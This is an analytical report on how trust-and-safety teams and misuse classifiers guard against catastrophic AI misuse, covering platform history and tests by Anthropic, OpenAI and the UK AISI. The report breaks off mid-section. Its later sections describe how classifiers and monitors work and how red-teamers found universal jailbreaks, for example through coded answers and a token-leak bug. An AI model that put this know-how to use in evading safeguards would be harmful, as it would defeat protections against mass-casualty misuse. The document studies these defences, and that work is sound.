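# Trust-and-safety teams as a defense against catastrophic AI misuse

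## What trust-and-safety teams do, and what catastrophic misuse would demand of them

A trust-and-safety team sets rules for the use of an online service, detects violations and acts on them. Social networks, marketplaces, dating apps and cryptocurrency exchanges employ such teams to combat scams, harassment, terrorist propaganda and images of child sexual abuse. *What We Do*, an introduction by the field's professional association, TSPA, describes the core of the job as deciding which content and behavior a service will accept. Shulruff and Menking point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (2026), a study based on 47 interviews, that research on the field has focused on the moderators who review posts, but most practitioners do other work. The field includes operations, engineering, law and public policy.

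Companies that sell access to AI models now run the same kind of team. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its team Safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team's work predates that name, since an earlier help page, Anthropic's *Trust and safety warnings and appeals*, sent banned users to "our Trust & Safety team". Some of the staff came from older online businesses. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, previously built the trust-and-safety organization of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's biography, *Jacob Klein*.

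### One user's path through enforcement

Someone who opens a Claude account to get help with malicious software still accepts Anthropic's usage policy, the published rules on what people may not use its models for. Anthropic tests these rules with outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety, who give the model difficult prompts and study its answers.

The model will probably refuse the first request, because Anthropic trains its models to decline such work. If the user rewords the request until the model complies, the next obstacle is a misuse classifier, a separate model that scores requests or answers for prohibited content. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each to detect a particular harm, over trillions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). When a classifier detects prohibited content, the system can add instructions that steer the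 model's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer altogether.

A flag can also bring in a human reviewer, who reads the conversation and judges whether the classifier was right. Often it will be wrong, because what a security teacher or a crime novelist writes may look alarming. A harmless user or request flagged as dangerous is called a false positive. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, but they may be harder to fool. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for severe risks from highly capable AI, makes this point about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. Some jailbreaks work on language models across many requests, and a monitor built from a language model may be vulnerable to them too.

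If the reviewer agrees with the flag, the user may get a warning, and repeated violations can lead to a ban, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Customers who connect their own software to the model through its programming interface (API) get warnings based on the level of violations across their entire account. One account may carry traffic from thousands of people, so the offender may be someone who uses the customer's software and has never dealt with Anthropic.

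The banned user can log in and fill out a form to appeal. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a similar procedure, and its *Why did I receive a warning about my account* directs users to an appeal link in the warning email. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company received 398,000 appeals between January and June 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. The figures cannot show how many wrongly banned users never appealed.

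For most people the matter ends there. If the account looks like part of something larger, investigators take over. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists their steps as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share. They use account-level monitoring, which means judging a user's activity over many sessions instead of one request at a time. One technique is to summarize each interaction and then analyze the summaries together, which can expose a scheme whose individual requests all look innocent. Investigators also compare the company's records with outside threat reports and watch the forums where hackers talk. When they find that several accounts serve one operation, they ban them all, and colleagues use the findings to improve the classifiers.

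The team may then share what it learned with other companies or a government, or report the user to the police on its own initiative, which is called law-enforcement referral. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) divide this process into five stages: the conversation, detection, review, referral and use in criminal proceedings. They read 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that no company discloses the specific facts that decide a referral.

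### The first public cases

OpenAI began reporting publicly on malicious users on February 14, 2024, in a joint disclosure with Microsoft. It announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that it had closed the accounts of five hacking groups, two affiliated with China and one each with Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its models to translate, fix code, look up public information and draft material for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software. OpenAI judged that the models offered them only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could do with public non-AI tools.

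Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them working for states, by their online identities and infrastructure. *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (Microsoft, 2024) explains that the company's analysts found these groups by recognizing activity from known infrastructure, which they passed to OpenAI. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that an AI company can remove an adversary somebody has already identified, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a group nobody has identified.

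Microsoft also published principles for such cases, saying it would disable the accounts, notify other AI providers whose services a group was using, and report publicly on what it had done. The practice then became routine. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It has kept publishing such reports, including its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

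### Catastrophic misuse, and the case for expecting little of it

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause mass death or comparable damage, for example with a pathogen or an attack on vital infrastructure. It differs from misalignment, in which the AI system itself pursues harmful aims. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. The two can mix, as when a misaligned system recruits a human criminal, but they call for different defenses, since banning a user's account does not stop a model that has harmful aims of its own.

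Catastrophic misuse of AI does not clearly belong to either trust and safety or alignment research. In *AI Safety Part I*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Stamos assigns the immediate question of how people misuse AI to trust and safety, and existential risk to the separate community of alignment researchers. Someone who plans a pandemic with a chatbot's help is the kind of abusive user that trust-and-safety teams handle, but the scale of the threat is one that normally concerns alignment researchers.

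Some people who work on AI risk think the problem of catastrophic misuse is well on its way to being solved. They reason that AI companies already have functioning institutions to stop misuse, and a commercial motive to do so, since a company whose product helped cause a massacre would face lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. They therefore expect companies to pay for prevention without being urged to, leaving little risk of catastrophic misuse.

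*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for part of this view in more detail. It was written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the reference models. Anyone determined enough could jailbreak them, and the proposal does not depend on models becoming harder to jailbreak. For biology, Redwood would remove the dangerous subject matter from the main model and offer a second, more expensive model to users who submit a passport or similar proof of identity. Several different monitoring models would score every exchange, and human experts would audit the most suspicious ones. Anyone caught planning an attack would be permanently banned and reported to the FBI. The plan fails only if an attacker can repeatedly fool both the answering model and all the monitors.

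Redwood argues that companies could do this at tolerable cost, but calls it unclear whether such measures "will happen by default". The proposal also doesn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's monitoring. Commercial incentives are mixed too, because monitoring costs money, slows answers and blocks legitimate customers, a trade-off that Shah and colleagues describe. Companies face these drawbacks every day to guard against a catastrophe that may never happen.

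### How the task differs from spam and fraud

People trust these teams largely because of their record against ordinary abuse. Catastrophic misuse differs from spam and fraud in four ways, and each could make that record a poor predictor of how well the teams would prevent it.

Dangerous users are far rarer than ordinary abusers. Ordinary abuse is common enough to give defenders plenty of examples to learn from. The American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material received more than 20 million reports in 2024, and platforms find known images by matching uploads against shared lists of digital fingerprints (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, 2026). Nobody has a comparable set of examples of people preparing a biological attack. The share of all users who are dangerous is called the base rate. If it is a few people among hundreds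 of millions, almost every alarm will concern someone harmless.

A single failure to stop catastrophic misuse may also be intolerable, whereas a mail provider that lets through one scam message in a thousand has done its job well. Redwood roughly estimates that a company might only need to keep criminal queries under 100,000 to keep the damage from AI-assisted cybercrime below $100 million, but that a few hundred queries could be too many when the goal is a biological weapon.

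Redwood still considers the biological case manageable, because it assumes that an amateur needs a lot of advice. If a plot takes 100 queries and the monitors have just a 5 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching the plotter is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. But if ten good answers are enough, the same monitors catch the plotter only about 40 percent of the time. The formula also treats queries as independent, although someone who has found wording that gets past the monitors can presumably use it again. And if 200 groups tried, a 99.4 percent catch rate would still let about one of them through on average. Redwood addresses this last problem with a tripwire. If more than three FBI investigations are open, the company either shuts down the biology service or makes the monitoring much more reliable.

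Fraudsters work for profit, so a defender can often win by making fraud cost more than it earns, but a state can keep operating at a loss. OpenAI noted in its first disclosure that state-affiliated groups may have advanced technology, large financial resources and skilled personnel, and conceded that it would not stop every instance of misuse. Such a group can replace lost accounts and wait. It can also divide its work among suppliers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operators who use different AI models at different points of one operation, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts, so each company sees only part of the operation. Safety tests have trouble reproducing this kind of effort. To compensate, Shah and colleagues suggest giving a company's own testers unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenses.

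However, states may not be the users AI helps most. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much more an actor can do with a model than with other available means. A government with its own weapons laboratories might gain little. Redwood's biological scenario involves a small group without top experts, which would get stuck without a model's advice. Such a group has less money and patience than a state, but Microsoft probably has no record of it.

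The last difference is that the harm cannot be reversed. A bank can return stolen money and a platform can delete a post, but banning a user who has already released a pathogen does not undo the release. This is a problem for the way trust-and-safety teams have learned to work. Kelley and colleagues write that the field long worked reactively, removing what users reported or answering legal requests after the harm had occurred, although it is now moving toward building safety into products from the start. Teams "are most often born in a crisis", according to *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, Maxim, Parecki and Cornett's account of the work at Zoom. For severe harms, Shah and colleagues write, developers "cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before they choose their defenses. Developers also lose the usual way of checking those defenses. When a spam filter stops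 working, inboxes fill within hours, but a year without a catastrophe could mean either that the safeguards worked or that nobody capable tried.

### Who publishes the evidence

Most of what the public knows about this work comes from the companies that do it. They publish ban totals, test results for new models, and threat-intelligence reports, which describe malicious users they investigated and disrupted. Outside researchers can attack a model's safeguards and publish what they find, but they cannot observe investigations or search accounts for cases the investigators missed, because only the company holds the conversations. Since the reports cover only misuse that was caught, nobody can use them to calculate what share of misuse the companies catch.

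Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That headline figure combines violations of the usage policy with breaches of the terms of service and sign-ups from countries where the company does not offer Claude. It does not show how many of the banned users, if any, intended mass murder.

The companies' incentives make the gaps worse. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an outside assessment of what AI developers disclose, good results on capability tests attract customers, while a candid account of risks may invite lawsuits. Companies scored 32 percent on the index's questions about risk. They often disclosed which safeguards they use, but not how well those safeguards work.

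Outside graders who depend on public documents can also miss work that exists. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their promises to the US government, including one to empower their trust-and-safety teams. OpenAI got no credit for that promise because the graders found no relevant mention of such a team. Yet OpenAI had named its Intelligence and Investigations team in February 2024, in the post about the five hacking groups.

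## What platform abuse teams achieved against spam, fraud and terrorist content

Older online platforms have a longer public record than AI companies, and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has the fullest. Meta publishes how much it removes and estimates how much it misses. Reporters have also seen internal documents that are less flattering.

### Spam and fake accounts

A fake Facebook account costs almost nothing to make. Meta (2026) reported under the European Union's code on disinformation that Facebook acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) reports that an advertising trade body added up Meta's figures for the whole year and got 3.5 billion. This total excludes the millions of sign-ups that Facebook blocks every day, which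 Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* does not count.

Removal totals are a poor measure of success because they rise whenever attackers make more accounts. Meta therefore also estimates prevalence, or how much abuse remains on the service. It estimated that fake accounts rose from about 4 percent of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter to 5 percent in the fourth, even though removals rose by more than half.

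Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026) reports that Facebook found 99.9 percent of the fake accounts it removed in the fourth quarter before any user had reported them. For the 157 million pieces of spam it removed, the share was 99.5 percent. These percentages cover only what Facebook removed, so they leave out fake accounts that nobody noticed. The 5 percent estimate is a better guide to what gets through.

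Meta has kept fake accounts to a few percent of users but has not eliminated them. That is probably good enough for a social network, which still works when people get some odd friend requests.

Spammers are vulnerable because they need volume, and accounts made in bulk tend to resemble one another. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of 575,000 accounts, created mostly in Pakistan and apparently held for later scams. The accounts had posted little or nothing, so Meta's usual detectors had almost no behavior to analyze. But a script had generated their names in Hindi, and some were unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants. These names, along with other signs at registration, exposed the whole network. A person who opened a single account under a plausible name would not have left such a pattern.

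Enforcement at this scale also penalizes innocent people. Meta's precision (the share of its enforcement actions that were correct) averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to the 2026 edition of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. About one action in eleven on Facebook was therefore a mistake. A few months earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. The two figures are compatible because the second is a share of all posts, including the harmless ones Meta never touched.

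### Known illegal images

Platforms rely heavily on hash matching to recognize copies of child sexual abuse images. A hash is a string of letters and numbers, computed from a file, that serves as its fingerprint. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and gets them taken down, maintains one of the main hash lists. The IWF's *All-time hash data* explains how the charity builds the list.

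An analyst looks at the image and decides whether it is criminal and how severe it is. A separate team checks these gradings for accuracy. Software then computes the image's hash and adds it to the list, which the IWF shares with companies and the police. When someone uploads a picture to a participating service, the service computes its hash and checks it against the list. If the hash is on the list, the service can block the picture without any employee having to see it. The list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, and 54 member organizations subscribed to it that year.

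Hash matching is fast and takes little computing power, and a match is strong evidence because a person has already judged the original. Changing one pixel changes the simplest kind of hash, so platforms also use hashes that tolerate small edits.

Hash matching cannot recognize a new image. Of the 514,831 images and videos that the IWF assessed in 2025, 317,101 were new to its list. A service that relied on the list would have let them through until an analyst had graded them.

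Image generators make this weakness worse because they can produce unlimited new material. The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The increase in videos came earlier. The IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels* (2026) reports 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up 26,362 percent, which implies there were 13 in 2024.

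Some abuse involves no file that a service could match. Meta's platforms sent 2.6 million reports of child exploitation to the American clearinghouse in the fourth quarter of 2025. More than 2 million were about shared photos and videos, but over 660,000 were about adults' behavior toward children, such as asking them for sexual images. A platform has to interpret conversations to find those cases. AI companies have to do the same with nearly all of their traffic, because two people who want the same dangerous help will word their requests differently.

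### The Christchurch video and terrorist content

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. The 17-minute broadcast had fewer than 200 views while live. The first user report came 12 minutes after it ended, according to *Update on New Zealand* (2019) by Sonderby, a senior Facebook lawyer. Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy hosted on another site.

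Facebook's software for detecting violent video did not detect the video of the New Zealand attack. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen, a Facebook vice president, explained that such a system needs many thousands of examples to learn from, and that there were too few videos of this kind. More sensitive software might have flagged thousands of livestreamed video games, and reviewers busy with those could have missed a real attack.

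The procedure for human reports failed as well. Facebook prioritized reports about videos that were still live, but it prioritized reports about videos that had just ended only if the user reported a suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video chose a different reason, so Facebook did not prioritize the report.

Facebook did much better once it had the video and could search for copies. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million of them, blocking 1.2 million at upload and taking down the other 300,000 or so after they had gone online. Some uploaders kept editing the video to defeat the matching software, while others did so unintentionally by filming it off a television or recording their screens. Facebook eventually identified more than 800 visually distinct versions. It caught some of them by matching the soundtrack, which stayed the same when the picture changed.

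Facebook passed these versions to other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body whose members share a database of hashes of terrorist material. This lets a member block a video that only another member has seen before. The database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024*. GIFCT also has a procedure for sharing information during an attack. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that it activated this procedure seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, and that Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025.

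A better detector would have limited the spread of the Christchurch footage, but the killing had already begun when the broadcast started. Platforms mostly deal with the publicity around terrorism, and removing copies of a video still does some good even after a million have been posted.

Organized terrorist groups are a more persistent problem than a single video because their members come back. In December 2024, Meta removed about 1,100 accounts, pages and other assets belonging to one terrorist organization, with the largest numbers in countries such as Syria and Iraq. Two months later, several specialist teams removed another 4,300 in a two-week effort. Meta needed further rounds throughout 2025, and removed about 8,900 in total during 2025 and early 2026.

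Part of the problem came from other platforms, where changes in enforcement had driven propaganda networks to look elsewhere. Meta did see members of the group complain about how hard their daily work had become, and some wanted to leave its platforms. This is decent evidence that enforcement made it harder for the group to operate, though it comes only from Meta.

### State influence campaigns

Governments and their contractors also run networks of fake accounts to sway opinion abroad. Meta removes these networks for deceiving people about who is behind them, whatever they post. Between 2017, when it began publishing its findings, and August 2026, it traced 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China.

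Investigators find networks of fake accounts through technical traces and coordinated behavior. Meta detected generative AI in every network it described in its August report, but the method still works because a convincing AI-written biography does not help an account much if it behaves in step with a dozen others.

Many of the networks were small when Meta removed them. One Russian operation had invented a think tank with AI-generated analysts who spoke to the camera. It had spent about $6,400 on advertising, but its Facebook pages had about 200 followers. Others had more, including a network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, whose pages had 184,200 followers. Nobody can say how typical either case is, because the record leaves out networks that Meta has not found.

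The best-documented case of a campaign that keeps returning is Doppelganger, a Russian operation that Meta first reported in 2022 and linked to a Moscow public relations company, the Social Design Agency. Meta's systems block most of its advertisements before anyone sees them, but its operators keep submitting more. They stopped for over a month in late January 2026, then came back in March with a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. By late May they had returned to targeting France and Germany. Meanwhile, the organizations behind Doppelganger had set up several smaller campaigns that used different tactics.

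Meta concludes that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them," and applies this to scam compounds and commercial spyware companies too. Intellexa, which sells the spyware Predator, was still creating accounts on Facebook and Instagram after international sanctions and repeated removals.

Against propaganda, a defense that only causes delay is still useful. An operation that keeps losing its accounts struggles to build an audience, and much of its work is worthless after an election. An attacker seeking a few good answers from an AI model doesn't need an audience, so losing an account may delay that person by only a few days.

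### Scam advertising

In the cases so far, Meta earned little or nothing from the abuse it was fighting, but scammers pay Meta to show their ads. People who expect AI companies to handle misuse well often believe that self-interest will make a company pay for prevention, and scam advertising offers a test of that belief.

In November 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described internal Meta documents in a prize-winning article listed in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day that showed clear signs of fraud. These ads alone brought in about $7 billion a year.

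Meta's systems had flagged many of these advertisers as suspicious, but the company banned an advertiser only when its software put the probability of fraud at 95 percent or higher. Below that threshold, it charged likely scammers more for their ads. This rule protected both honest businesses and Meta's revenue. If the software accurately scored 100 advertisers at 90 percent, about 90 of them would be frauds, and all 100 could keep advertising.

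Other documents suggest that revenue mattered a lot. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers was not supposed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Some large advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the ads with the most legal risk.

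In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of these reports. The staff hoped to reduce that share to 75 percent.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents presented "a selective view". He called the 10 percent estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent over 18 months. It later reported removing more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone complained.

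These removals do not contradict the internal estimate, because Meta's 15 billion counts every time a user sees a suspicious ad, and a single ad can reach a very large number of people before Meta takes it down. Meta's revenue targets are more telling, because they show that it planned to tolerate a lot of fraud for years. After presenting their plans to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, and to 5.8 percent in 2027.

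Some of this does not apply to AI companies. A would-be mass murderer pays perhaps a monthly subscription, so no company has a financial reason to keep that customer. But blocking honest customers does lose revenue, and Meta's managers counted that loss in their revenue limit too. Meta's calculation also shows that the threat of penalties changes a company's behavior only when the penalties exceed the income at stake and the company expects to pay them.

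### How durable the teams are

Trust-and-safety teams grow and shrink with a company's priorities. Facebook more than doubled its safety and security staff in 2018, to over 30,000 people, about half of them content reviewers, as Rosen noted after Christchurch. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022 and dismissed a large part of its workforce within weeks, including many trust-and-safety staff.

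Meta had also laid off the whole team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, according to a planning document for the first half of 2023. The company was spending heavily on virtual reality and AI, and managers told safety staff to limit their use of its computers and just "keep the lights on". Stone acknowledged the layoffs but said that Meta had since greatly expanded its staff working on scam ads.

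Meta's work against fraud by Chinese advertisers came close to an experiment on how effective such a team is. Meta created an anti-fraud team for China in 2024, when it estimated that 19 percent of its advertising revenue from the country came from scams and other banned content. In the second half of that year, the team and its new tools cut the share to 9 percent. Then, Horwitz and Tham reported, Meta asked the team to pause its work after Zuckerberg had weighed in, and later disbanded it. Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By the middle of 2025, the share had risen to about 16 percent.

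Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it to disband but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta changed several things at once, so the rebound cannot be attributed to the loss of the team alone. Still, Meta had halved the problem in six months, and most of that gain was gone within a year.

A company can also weaken enforcement without firing anyone. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. By August it had cut wrongful enforcement in the United States by more than 75 percent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). That drop may partly reflect less enforcement overall, since Social Media Today, a trade publication, pointed out that Meta was also acting less often against terrorist and hateful content.

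### What carries over to AI misuse

AI companies can expect the methods platforms already use to work on abuse that is easy to carry out and repeated with little variation. Someone who uses a script to register thousands of chatbot accounts leaves much the same traces as someone who does it on Facebook.

A person planning a catastrophe is more like the Christchurch gunman, whose broadcast differed too much from earlier material for Facebook's software to detect it. Companies usually discover such rare and novel abuse late, often because someone outside the company reports it. AI companies do have one advantage over Facebook in 2019. A plot that depends on a model's advice might take weeks of conversation, all of which the company can examine before anyone is hurt. But other people can see and report abuse on a social network, whereas the only other person who knows about a plan discussed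 in a private chat with an AI model may be an accomplice.

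## How misuse classifiers judge requests, and how well they hold

Hash lists cannot catch newly worded requests, so AI companies rely on misuse classifiers. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of how it built and tested its Constitutional Classifiers. Both accounts cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### From a written rule to a blocked answer

Anthropic bases its classifiers on a set of rules in plain English, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons that prohibits some categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permits others, such as high-school chemistry and common medications. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would block far too much ordinary chemistry.

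Anthropic has a language model write its training examples, which avoids the shortage that hampered Facebook's software in the Christchurch case. The model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, writes requests for every category and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these texts and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifier does not learn just one style of wording. It also adds a large pool of harmless text. When a new danger emerges, staff can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for real cases. But invented examples may not resemble what a real plotter would type.

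The 2025 system had two classifiers, one that checked the user's request and one that checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer as soon as that estimate passed a threshold. A user might therefore see only the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

The threshold for blocking a request is a policy choice, like Meta's 95 percent rule for suspicious advertisers. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, such as chemistry students.

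### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and could earn up to $15,000.

The goal was a universal jailbreak, one that works on the vast majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on these jailbreaks because an amateur would need detailed help with many steps and could not tell when the model was wrong.

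In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the standard was similar detail to an unprotected model, the best attempt got six answered. One report looked like a complete success, but a bug in the product around the classifier had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer. The classifier itself had worked, but that would make no difference to a real attacker.

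The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. After the 3,000 hours of testing on that prototype, Anthropic built a more practical system and tested it with automated attacks. The new system refused over 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

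### A cheaper and stronger design

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found 13 high-risk jailbreaks against a system with the two-classifier design. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and those four took red-teamers an average of 27 hours each to find.

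The second classifier checked the answer without the request, which was part of the problem. An answer in coded language can look innocent on its own. Anthropic therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found high-risk jailbreaks. They found only one that worked on all eight questions, after 100 hours. But the new classifier cost 50 percent more to run.

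Anthropic reduced the compute needed by adding a lightweight first filter that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. This filter never blocks anyone by itself, so Anthropic can make it oversensitive without annoying users.

In the final version, the first filter is a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes many internal numbers for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. It averages over neighboring tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger it. Since the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds very little computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

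The probe and the separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so Anthropic combines their scores, and an attacker has to find wording that gets past both.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost (two classifiers = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
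| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on only about 5.5 percent, so the next stage had far less to check.

The security gain from the last step is less certain. If the final system were no better than the one before it, red-teamers would have found an average of about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and one or none about half the time. The final system also refused slightly more real traffic than the two before it.

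No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is encouraging, but bounty participants had not found one against the previous system either, and experts outside the bounty later did so with substantial effort and automated tools.

### OpenAI's biological monitor

OpenAI also uses two stages, but it sorts by topic first. A "fast, topical classifier model" determines whether content is related to biology, according to an OpenAI document that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Biological content then goes to a check that uses more computation. At least some of OpenAI's monitors are models that reason in writing before giving a verdict, and OpenAI let British government testers read that reasoning.

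This design sends every conversation about biology, including a student's homework, to the compute-intensive second stage. An attacker can avoid that check only by hiding that the conversation is about biology. Anthropic's probe instead flags signs of harm or of a jailbreak, so most homework never reaches the second stage, but an attacker whose messages aren't flagged also avoids it.

The companies' published results do not show which approach is better. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use. One of these tests is usefully strict because it gives an automated attacker many attempts and passes the model only if it withstands all of them. A model with a 99 percent chance of refusing each attack, independent of the others, would withstand a series of 100 only about 37 percent of the time.

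OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. For them, the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. This avoids imposing the same limits on everyone, but it depends on flagging the right people.

### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests companies' safeguards by attacking them with the companies' cooperation. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined.

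Some systems took longer to break than others. An AISI expert broke one leading model's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking those of another leading model, released six months later, took over seven hours and a new technique. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort and expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two models, so it shows what a well-defended system can achieve, not how the whole industry has changed.

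Progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI's Xander Davies reported that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money each company put into its defenses. This counts against the view that commercial self-interest will prevent misuse, since all the companies had that interest but only some had built strong defenses.

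Official testers sometimes have help that a criminal would lack. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. The time testers take to break safeguards with this kind of help probably understates how long an outsider would need. The help also makes the tests more useful to the company. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses including universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic changed the architecture in response, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

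In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do much of the search for jailbreaks, the number of hours a human expert needs to find one becomes a less reliable measure of safety.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks and did not seem to make the model less skilled. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. These results concern cybersecurity, so they do not show that the biological safeguards from 2025 had become weaker.

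### Claude Fable 5 and the Amazon report

In June 2026 a single bypass led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems.

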